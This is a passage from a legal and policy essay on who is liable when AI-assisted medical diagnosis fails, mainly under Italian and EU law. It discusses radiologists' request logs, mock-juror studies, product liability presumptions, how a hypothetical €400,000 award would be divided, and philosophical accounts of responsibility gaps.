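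To find a clinician negligent for not using an AI tool, a court would probably want evidence that the tool helps patients like the claimant, that it was working at the hospital that day, and that competent colleagues were using it or a guideline recommended it. Breast screening has the strongest evidence, from the Swedish trial, but the people running the screening programme decide whether to use AI. The first radiologist found negligent for not requesting AI is therefore more likely to be one who had an "analyse" button, knew that her colleagues used it, and did not press it.

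Under the Garante's rule, not using AI becomes a recorded choice, because a log of requests also shows the patients for whom a radiologist made none. If the log shows that her department's radiologists requested a nodule reading on 940 of the last 1,000 chest scans, the claimant has excellent evidence of what competent professionals there do. A hospital that follows the rule therefore collects evidence that could make requesting AI a duty rather than a choice.

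Logs of radiologists' requests for AI readings can be misleading evidence, because radiologists may request a reading to protect themselves from lawsuits rather than because it helps. If a court treated this habit as the standard of care, other radiologists would have to request AI readings too. A guideline based on trials would be a better basis for a duty than these logs.

A radiologist can answer a data protection complaint by saying that the Garante left the choice to her, but that doesn't answer a negligence claim. Doctors are also free to decide whether to order an X-ray, but courts hold them liable when they decide badly. She would have a better defence if she had recorded a reason, for instance that the manufacturer had not tested the program on patients with scarred lungs. But the Garante does not require doctors to give a reason for a request, and when they make no request, usually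 nothing is recorded.

*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians. One worried that documenting whether she had accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation could affect her liability. All ten feared that doctors would rely on AI without thinking critically, which could itself be negligent.

### Guidelines, doctors and hospitals in Italian law

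The main Italian statute on medical liability is Law 24 of 2017. Its parliamentary text (Camera dei deputati, *Disposizioni in materia di sicurezza delle cure e della persona assistita*, 2017) begins by making safe care part of the right to health. Article 5 requires health professionals to follow officially published guidelines, unless the particular case calls for something else, and to follow good clinical practice where no guideline exists.

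An AI program's advice is not a guideline in this sense, even if its developers trained it on guidelines. A doctor who departs from a guideline on the program's advice has to show why the guideline did not suit her patient. The program may have pointed out the reason, such as an unusual combination of test results, but she needs to be able to give it herself.

Article 7 of the law separates the liability of the hospital from that of the doctors who work there.

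| | Hospital | Doctor working in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Contract (Civil Code, Articles 1218 and 1228) | Tort (Civil Code, Article 2043) |
| What the patient proves | That the care caused the harm | That the care caused the harm and that the doctor was at fault |
| What the defendant must then prove | That the care was proper, or that it could not have avoided the failure | Nothing, unless the patient has proved fault |
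| Time limit for the claim | Ten years | Five years |

A doctor who has her own contract with the patient is in the same position as the hospital. Otherwise, the patient will usually find it easier to sue the hospital than the doctor, because the hospital answers for its doctors' mistakes and has to justify the care once he has proved causation. If he sues the hospital, the request log may matter more in a dispute between the hospital and the doctor. Under Article 9, the hospital can recover money from her only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and for gross negligence it can recover at most three times her gross annual pay. One unrequested AI reading would rarely be gross negligence, but signing AI reports without opening the scans might be.

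Criminal law draws a finer distinction, between lack of skill (*imperizia*) and carelessness or recklessness. According to NT+ Diritto's *Responsabilità medica solo per colpa grave, verso l'estensione dello scudo penale*, a professional who injures or kills a patient through lack of skill currently escapes punishment if she followed suitable guidelines or good practice, but one who was careless or reckless does not. The report accompanying a reform bill acknowledges that the line is uncertain, for example when someone handles a professional instrument clumsily. AI will raise similar doubts. A radiologist seems to lack skill if she misunderstands what a risk score of 7 means, but is careless if she accepts the score without looking at the image.

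The bill would treat all these faults alike. It would punish a professional who followed suitable guidelines or good practice only for gross negligence. Quotidiano Sanità's *Professioni sanitarie. La Camera approva il Ddl delega* (2026) reported on 28 October that the Chamber of Deputies had approved the bill at first reading and sent it to the Senate. Courts would have to consider staff shortages, poor organisation and emergencies, which would help a radiologist who had no time to check the AI. But doctors would still be punishable for slight fault where no guideline or good practice applies. Until guidelines address AI, that could include many decisions about whether to trust it. Doctors would also remain liable for slight fault in civil cases.

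Under Article 2236 of the Civil Code, a professional solving technical problems of special difficulty is liable only for intent or gross negligence. Courts apply this limit to lack of skill, not to carelessness. Reading a routine chest scan is not especially difficult, and adding AI should make it easier. The article could help a doctor who faces a very rare disease and an AI suggestion she cannot check. She might also argue that the program's opacity was itself a special difficulty, but that argument is weaker if she requested the program's advice when she could have worked without it.

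No published Italian judgment appears to have decided whether a doctor was negligent for following or ignoring medical AI. Civinini takes her examples from American lawsuits, including one over a medicines program with a faulty user interface, and calls the legal framework incomplete. Law 132 of 2025 instructed the government to write criteria for criminal liability that reflect how much control a person actually had over an AI system. It also required rules on who must prove what in civil claims. Commentators do not list medical liability among the areas where the decree of October 2026 added protections. A test based on actual control would favour clinicians, since a radiologist can decide whether to request a reading but not how the program reaches its answer or when it raises a flag.

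### What mock jurors decide

Because there are so few court judgments, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356, after excluding people who failed comprehension checks and a few others. Participants read about the ovarian cancer patient. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, the doctor followed or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision, so a higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

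Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians, recruited in 2023 and 2024. The table gives the average ratings.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
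| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected for the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected for the unusual one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' second figure as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

In the 2020 sample, agreeing with the AI mattered more than giving standard care. Doctors scored 1.22 points higher when they gave the dose the AI had recommended, whether that dose was standard or unusual. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised scores by 0.68 points. By 2023, the effect of agreeing with the AI had fallen to 0.42 points among Americans, and the effect of standard care to 0.29. Perhaps participants were less impressed by AI by then, although the two samples may also have differed in other ways.

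These results partly contradict the 2019 warning, because doctors who followed AI advice to depart from standard care were not clearly judged more harshly than those who rejected it. German physicians rated a dose five times the standard one as no less reasonable than the standard dose when the AI had recommended the higher dose. But neither experiment had a group in which the doctor worked without AI, so they cannot show whether using AI raises or lowers the risk of liability.

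An experiment on radiologists did include such a group. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two cases in which a radiologist had missed something, a bleed in the brain and an abnormality in the chest. For the brain bleed, these were the shares who sided with the patient:

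| Version of the brain-bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The researchers call the higher figure an "AI penalty". The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but participants were much more willing to blame her when the program had flagged the case correctly. Telling them the program's error rates reduced the blame, probably because it reminded them that the program also makes mistakes. A radiologist's lawyer would want those rates in evidence, and a hospital can provide them only if it has measured them.

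*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later study by the same research group, tested whether reading a scan without AI first affects how people judge a radiologist's mistake. In it, 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag for a brain bleed. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already visible, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when she had read it first without AI and then again with it.

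This is a reason to make radiologists record their own reading first, but an odd one, because the patient suffered the same injury in both versions and the radiologist who read twice missed the bleed twice. Participants may have judged her more favourably for taking more trouble. A hospital should adopt the procedure because it helps radiologists think independently, and treat any legal protection as a bonus.

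Blame can also move to the patient. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault in two cases outside medicine among a victim, the AI's user, the organisation that deployed it, and the AI itself. A third of them assigned some blame to the AI. When told that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, these participants often shifted that blame to the user and the victim, although the organisation had chosen the system. If people reason the same way about hospitals, a clinician could be given blame that people first placed on the software.

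These experiments do not predict what an Italian judge will do. In Italy, a professional judge rather than a jury decides malpractice claims, gives written reasons, and relies heavily on court-appointed experts. The losing side can appeal. Law 24 requires the experts to include a forensic doctor and at least one specialist in the field. The participants in the experiments read a short story alone, without hearing experts or discussing the case. The researchers also settled causation for them, although it is often the hardest part of a real claim.

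The German physicians are the closest match for Italy, because German courts also appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. Their ratings suggest that an Italian expert might be fairly lenient towards a doctor who followed AI and stricter with one who rejected its advice to give standard care. But the physicians came from four university hospitals, where doctors may be unusually comfortable with new technology, and they judged a drug dose, not a missed tumour. An Italian version of the experiment would ask court experts to judge a case involving a scan, and would include a scenario in which the doctor never requested the AI.

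### Paying and penalising clinicians for using AI

These experiments suggest that a doctor has a selfish reason to agree with AI, since she looks worse if she disagrees with it and turns out to be wrong. More liability doesn't necessarily lead to better use, though. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), a mathematical model, predicts that doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they worry about being sued. When liability is high, they may use it too much, because the manufacturer then invests more in accuracy and doctors rely on the better product. Nobody has yet shown that real doctors behave this way.

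Money can distort the choice more directly. The Garante warns about such conflicts of interest and treats avoiding them as the professional's ethical duty. This is a little unfair on an employee whose hospital wrote the bonus scheme, because she usually cannot refuse the scheme, even if she can refuse to let a bonus influence her.

Suppose a hospital pays radiologists €5 for each AI reading they request. If a false positive leads to a biopsy and a collapsed lung, the patient's lawyer will ask whether the radiologist requested the reading for the money. The payment doesn't prove that she was negligent, but it weakens her claim that she had a clinical reason for the request. A bonus for agreeing with the AI would be worse, because it would pay her not to exercise the judgement for which the law holds her responsible.

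Penalties cause a different problem, because a hospital that reprimands radiologists for rarely requesting AI has largely made the choice for them. It would then be unjust to hold one of them solely liable for choosing badly. A hospital can avoid both problems by paying radiologists for the time they spend checking results, whether or not they agree with the AI. It can still discipline a radiologist who ignores a guideline that requires AI, because that enforces the standard of care rather than a sales target.

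### Complaints to a medical regulator

A regulator can act against a doctor even if no patient was harmed, because it judges whether the doctor is fit to practise. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article in which Daniel Sokol reports that the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. Sokol also reports that the body handling negligence claims against the health service in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

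The GMC's general standards, *Good medical practice*, require doctors to work within the limits of their competence and to keep clear records. A doctor who requests AI readings without knowing what the scores mean could breach the first requirement even if every score is right. Sokol recommends that doctors have a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation beyond the fact that the system produced it, and that they write the reason down. For the man with the cough, the radiologist need only write, "AI flag reviewed; spot continues into a vessel on the next slices." If she turns out to be wrong, an expert can use that note to judge whether her mistake was reasonable.

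## How hospitals and manufacturers share the liability

A patient harmed by an AI-assisted misdiagnosis in Italy will usually sue the hospital, because the patient does not have to prove that anyone there was careless. The hospital may then try to recover some of the damages from the software's manufacturer. How much it recovers depends on product liability law, the purchase contract and insurance.

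### The hospital's own failings

A hospital is liable for its clinicians' mistakes, and it can also be liable when no clinician was at fault. In judgment 577 of 2008, the joint chambers of the Court of Cassation held that a hospital's contract with its patient covers staff, equipment and organisation as well as treatment. Software is part of the equipment, and a hospital can mishandle it at several stages.

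| Stage | Example of a failing |
|---|---|
| Buying | The hospital buys a program that nobody has tested on its make of scanner |
| Testing | It starts using the program without first trying it on old scans with known diagnoses |
| Configuring | It raises the alert threshold to reduce false alarms without checking how many more tumours the program will miss |
| Training | It does not tell radiologists that the program ignores the edges of the lung |
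| Monitoring | Nobody reads the manufacturer's safety notices |

Setting a high threshold is not negligent in itself, but the hospital's legal position is much stronger if it can show that somebody weighed false alarms against missed disease before choosing it.

The hospital chooses to use AI on a patient if the software runs automatically, whereas the clinician makes that choice if it runs on an express request. This may make little difference to the patient, because the hospital pays either way, but it matters more when the hospital and the clinician dispute who was to blame.

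Suppose a hospital learns in March that its program fails on scans from one machine, then scans a man on that machine in May. If the program runs automatically, the hospital is plainly at fault for leaving it on. If a radiologist requested the reading, the hospital could argue that using the program was her choice, but that argument is weak unless somebody had told her about the fault. By putting an "analyse" button on her screen, the hospital implied that the program was fit to use. A request should shift blame to the clinician only to the extent that she had the information to choose well.

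The request rule also exposes the hospital to claims that it should have used AI when it didn't. A woman whose cancer went unnoticed because nobody requested an AI reading may argue that the hospital should have run the software on everyone. The hospital can cite the Garante's 2023 guidance, which helps its defence, but that guidance covers data protection and does not set the standard of care.

### What makes diagnostic software defective

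Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. In the EU, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a directive of 1985. Cevolani (2025), in *La nuova disciplina europea della responsabilità per danno da prodotti difettosi*, finds that the new directive largely follows the old regime and that the main changes concern digital products and proof. Both changes matter for medical AI. The definition of a product now expressly includes software, except free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

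A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after sale, and safety recalls. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, as a tumour detector's arguably is, they must also consider its failure to do so.

A missed tumour does not prove a defect, however. If the manufacturer states that its program finds 90 per cent of tumours and it does, the other 10 per cent are expected misses. A program is also not defective merely because a better one exists. A patient has a stronger case if the program performs worse than the manufacturer stated, or fails on a group of patients for whom the manufacturer sold it.

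The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and the resulting financial losses, such as lost earnings. How far claimants can recover non-material losses depends on national law. Only natural persons can claim, so a hospital cannot use the directive to recover the cost of repeating 3,000 scans.

Anyone who develops a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer, including a hospital that builds its own AI. So does anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Retraining a program on local patients' data could count as a substantial modification, but choosing a threshold within the range the manufacturer allows probably would not.

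Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice on the old Product Liability Directive distinguish between hospitals that make a product and hospitals that only use one. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish public hospital had prepared a fluid for flushing a donated kidney, and the fluid ruined the kidney. The Court held that public funding of the treatment did not exempt the hospital from liability as a producer. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a faulty heated mattress burned a boy during surgery in a French hospital. The hospital had only used the mattress, so the directive did not make it liable, but the Court allowed France to hold it liable without fault under national rules.

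### Proving the defect and its effect

The patient must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, which is hard when the evidence is in the manufacturer's files. A patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can therefore ask the court to order disclosure, with protection for trade secrets. The patient might ask for error rates on each make of scanner, or for complaints from other hospitals.

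The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The court also presumes a defect or causation if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, but the patient must still show that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

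A presumption of causation can help a patient who cannot show that a fault probably caused a missed diagnosis. Suppose a program normally finds 90 of 100 tumours, but a fault reduces this to 60 on images from one scanner. It would have missed about 10 of those 40 tumours anyway, so the chance that the fault explains any one miss is 30 in 40, or 75 per cent. An Italian court, which asks whether causation is more probable than not, could find for the patient on this point without a presumption. If the fault reduces detection only to 85, the chance is 5 in 15, or 33 per cent, and the patient would probably lose without a presumption. The manufacturer could still use the same figures to rebut the presumption.

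The patient must also show that the program's miss delayed his treatment. If the radiologist never looked at the AI result, the fault in the software did not cause the delay.

Manufacturers have several defences. One is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Another is that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but this defence fails if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update and the manufacturer still controls the product, as it does when it can send updates. A radiologist's carelessness also does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient.

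Claims expire three years after the patient knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. They also expire 10 years after the product went on the market, or 25 years after if the injury was slow to appear.

### Italy, Germany and the abandoned AI directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this second date from 9 December. Software that a hospital bought in 2024 stays under the old rules, so the new presumptions don't apply to it.

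The Italian government sent its draft decree, Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante attuazione della direttiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2026), to Parliament on 7 August. Radio Radicale's *Commissione Giustizia della Camera* (2026) records that the Chamber's Justice Committee was still hearing from a consumer group, lawyers and law professors on 16 September. The draft still has the uncorrected date. It applies the new rules to products marketed after 9 December and the old rules to products marketed before it, so neither set would cover a program first sold on 9 December itself.

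Under the draft, if a court has found one product defective, others from the same production series are also presumed defective. Because every copy of a software version is identical, one successful lawsuit could help patients across the country. Manufacturers may challenge this presumption, because the directive's articles don't include it and the directive forbids national rules stricter than its own.

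If Italy misses the deadline, a patient cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company, as the Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994), an Italian case. Italian judges would still have to interpret the existing Consumer Code in line with the directive as far as the Code's wording allows.

In December 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to replace its 1989 Product Liability Act entirely. The 1989 act caps a producer's total liability for injuries from identical defective products at €85 million. The new directive does not allow such a cap, which might have limited what a manufacturer owed for a fault repeated in hundreds of hospitals.

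Product liability law does not apply to a hospital that merely uses AI badly. Claims against such a hospital depend on fault, and in September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants in these cases. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

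### What Italy did with Law 132's mandate

Italy has since adopted similar rules on its own. Law 132 of 2025 required the government to create civil remedies for people harmed by AI, including rules on the burden of proof that take account of the AI Act's risk classes and duties. The government did so in Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, which is separate from the October decree on training and employment. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) lists four tools for injured people: access to technical documents, a presumed causal link between a breach and the harm, the option to sue in a court near home, and a direct claim against the liable party's insurer.

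According to Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a court can order the defendant to disclose information on risk management and human oversight. If the defendant disobeys, the judge may count that as evidence. The directive is stricter and requires the judge to presume a defect in that case.

The government's explanatory report on the draft, in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), describes these tools as procedural. They help a patient prove and enforce a claim, but they do not determine whether a radiologist was negligent for ignoring AI, or how the radiologist, the hospital and the manufacturer should share the damages. The Garante's request for rules on the clinician's choice therefore remains unanswered.

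The presumption of causation may also help few patients for now. It requires a breach, presumably of an AI Act duty, and most of those duties do not apply to diagnostic devices until August 2028. The decree also makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to endanger life by failing to adopt required safety or oversight measures for high-risk AI. The same delay probably limits when this crime applies.

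The preamble to the draft, reproduced in Camera dei Deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), cites Articles 2050 and 2051 of the Civil Code. These articles make anyone who carries on a dangerous activity, or has custody of a thing that causes harm, liable unless they prove a specific excuse. Citing the articles does not make AI diagnosis a dangerous activity. Patients also have less need of these articles when they sue a hospital under its contract with them.

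### A missed tumour and €400,000

Suppose a court values the harm from a missed tumour at €400,000 and finds that three failures together caused it. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The manufacturer marketed the program in 2027, after Italy had adopted the draft decree unchanged.
- It had known for four months that the program missed tumours on images from one make of scanner. It sent hospitals a notice but no repair.
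- Nobody at the hospital read the notice, and the hospital did not check the program's results.
- An employed radiologist spent 40 seconds on the scan, accepted the program's all-clear, and missed a tumour that a competent colleague would have seen. She was negligent, but not grossly so.
- The court attributes 50 per cent of the responsibility to the manufacturer, 35 per cent to the hospital's own failings and 15 per cent to the radiologist.

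The percentages are invented, and no statute fixes them. Article 2055 of the Civil Code divides the cost according to the seriousness of each party's fault and its consequences, or equally in case of doubt. The draft decree applies a similar test to companies that share liability for a product, but also considers the size of the risk attributable to each company.

The patient can sue the hospital, the manufacturer or the radiologist for the whole €400,000, though she can collect it only once. If she sues the manufacturer, she has to prove the defect, with the help of the presumptions. Suing the radiologist alone makes little sense when a claim against the hospital is easier to prove.

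If the hospital pays, it can recover €200,000 from the manufacturer. The directive gives a right of recourse only against companies in the supply chain, so the hospital has to rely on Article 2055 or take over the patient's claim. The directive allows a person who takes over a patient's claim to bring it, so the hospital may also benefit from the patient's presumptions. The hospital bears the other €200,000 because it can't recover anything from the radiologist under Law 24 of 2017, which requires gross negligence. If the radiologist had been grossly negligent, the hospital could have claimed the radiologist's €60,000.

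If the manufacturer pays first, it can claim €200,000 from the hospital, which is liable for the radiologist's share as well as its own. The manufacturer might instead try to claim the radiologist's €60,000 share directly from her. It is unclear whether Law 24 protects her against a claim by someone other than her employer.

Whether the radiologist requested the AI reading barely changes these figures. If she did, the hospital could ask the court to raise her share, but she did not know about the fault. Even if the court agreed, the hospital would pay that share unless she had been grossly negligent.

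Contract terms can change the figures a great deal. The table shows what the manufacturer and the hospital each finally pay under different agreements.

| Agreement between manufacturer and hospital | If the patient sues the hospital | If the patient sues the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| No special terms | Manufacturer €200,000; hospital €200,000 | Manufacturer €200,000; hospital €200,000 |
| Manufacturer's liability to the hospital capped at €60,000 | Manufacturer €60,000; hospital €340,000 | Manufacturer €200,000; hospital €200,000 |
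| Manufacturer covers all claims involving a software fault | Manufacturer €400,000; hospital nothing | Manufacturer €400,000; hospital nothing |
| Hospital covers all patients' claims | Manufacturer nothing; hospital €400,000 | Manufacturer nothing; hospital €400,000 |

None of these terms binds the patient, because the directive does not let a manufacturer limit its liability to her by contract. A cap therefore protects the manufacturer only when the hospital pays her first, so whether she sues the hospital or the manufacturer determines which of them bears €140,000.

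The cap might be void here anyway, because Article 1229 of the Civil Code voids any advance agreement limiting liability for gross negligence. A manufacturer that left a dangerous fault unrepaired for four months may well have been grossly negligent. A hospital should still not sign such a cap in the hope of escaping it later.

Who provides the money depends on the hospital's insurance. Suppose the hospital pays the first €250,000 of any claim and its insurer covers the rest. With no special terms, the hospital's €200,000 share is below that limit, so the insurer pays nothing. With the cap, the hospital owes €340,000, of which the insurer pays €90,000. The insurer therefore has a good reason to read the software contract before setting a premium.

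Patients could already claim directly from a hospital's insurer under Law 24, so Decree 160 seems most useful for claims against the manufacturer's insurer, if there is one. NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* (2026) pointed out that the draft introduced the direct claim without requiring anyone to buy insurance. EU medical device law does require manufacturers to have enough financial cover for product liability, in proportion to their size and the risk of the device.

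That cover may not be enough if one fault harms many patients. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in September that Antonio Rosario De Pascalis, head of research at Italy's insurance regulator, IVASS, had warned that an error in a model used by thousands of businesses could produce a series of linked claims. He also said insurers do not yet know how often advanced AI causes harm or how much that harm costs. If the fault in the example harmed one patient in each of 200 hospitals, the manufacturer's share would be €40 million. A policy capped at €10 million in total would provide €50,000 per patient. If the manufacturer then went bankrupt, each hospital would have to pay the remaining €150,000 of the manufacturer's share, as well as its own.

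### The responsibility gap

Dividing compensation between a hospital and a manufacturer does not show that anyone deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that some machines act in ways for which nobody deserves blame.

1. A person can fairly answer for what a machine does only if she can understand, predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict or control.
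3. Nobody can therefore fairly answer for some of the harm it does.

Matthias thought society had to either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

Manufacturers can arguably answer for risks they understand only as averages. A manufacturer may not know which tumours its program will miss, but testing can show that the program misses about 10 in 100. Similarly, a company that sells a vaccine does not know who will react badly to it, but people generally still consider the company to have some responsibility for the reactions. Many diagnostic programs also stop learning before they go on sale, which makes their error rates easier to measure. The argument is weaker for a system that keeps changing, because earlier tests may not reflect its current error rate.

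Another reply is that the law can make someone pay without deciding who deserves blame, as the directive does. That meets the need for compensation, but Matthias was writing about moral responsibility, and a patient who receives €400,000 may still want to know who wronged her.

There is no gap in the €400,000 example, because the company left a fault unrepaired, the hospital ignored a notice and the doctor hurried. Matthias's problem is more serious when everyone has behaved well. If a properly tested program and a careful radiologist both miss a very faint tumour, the program is not defective and the radiologist is not negligent, so the patient may get no compensation. The same could happen before AI, when a careful doctor missed a faint tumour on her own. AI creates a new gap only if its failures are harder to foresee than a doctor's.

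### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This would protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash.

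One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Elish argued that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

The radiologist in the €400,000 example could end up in the same position. She bears 15 per cent of the responsibility, but her name is on the report and, if she requested the reading, in the request log. Whoever ignored the safety notice may be hard to identify.

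Elish's argument does not show that operators are innocent. The radiologist hurried and missed a tumour that a competent colleague would have seen, so it is fair to blame her, provided the blame is proportionate and the others also receive their share. Elish's evidence is a few well-known accidents, so it cannot show how often operators take blame that belongs to others.

The law can also reduce the burden on doctors, as in Italy, which limits what a hospital can recover from them. But those limits protect the radiologist only financially. A prosecutor can still charge her, and a news report can name her and not the software. A fuller log would reduce that risk if it also recorded who was supposed to read the safety notices.

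The two theories are compatible. When nobody seems fairly responsible for a machine's mistake, people may blame the person closest to it.

### A developer that accepts liability

Autonomous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease is a useful test of both theories. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect the disease without a doctor interpreting the images. A staff member at a family doctor's office photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to a specialist or another test in 12 months.

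The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, argues that a company whose product makes the diagnosis should answer for it as a doctor would. The American Medical Association adopted a similar policy for autonomous AI in 2019.

The developer accepted this liability knowing that its product makes mistakes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The software detected 87.2 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others. If 240 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, about the proportion in the trial, the software would miss about 31 of them and wrongly refer about 71 of the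 others.

This is a good answer to Matthias's first premise. The company cannot predict which 31 patients its software will miss, but it can estimate their number, insure against claims and include the cost in its price. The test reveals less about his second premise, because the authorised system does not keep learning from the patients it examines.

The arrangement also largely avoids Elish's problem. The person who takes the photograph is nearest to the machine, but nobody expects her to check the diagnosis, so it would be hard to blame her for a wrong one. The company that controls the decision is liable instead.

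But a promise to accept liability doesn't mean the company will compensate all 31 patients, since a miss within the expected rate may be neither negligent nor a sign of a defect. The promise also wouldn't ordinarily cover a clinic that tests someone for whom the system is not authorised, or one that loses the referral letter. And the company can pay only as much as its assets and insurance allow.

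Such a clinic could easily meet the Garante's request rule, because a doctor or nurse can order the test for each patient. Article 7 of Law 132 would be harder to meet, because it leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. In Italy, a doctor would therefore have to confirm each result. The developer would then have a reason to withdraw its promise, because it would no longer control the final decision.

This is probably why makers of decision support rarely make the same offer. Their software is only part of a diagnosis, and a radiologist can ignore a correct flag or accept a wrong all-clear. Manufacturers could still accept liability for the part they control. A hospital could ask the manufacturer to guarantee that the software will find at least 85 per cent of tumours in an agreed yearly audit, and to cover claims from missed tumours if it finds fewer. The manufacturer would then answer for the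 software's accuracy, and the hospital for how its staff used the results.
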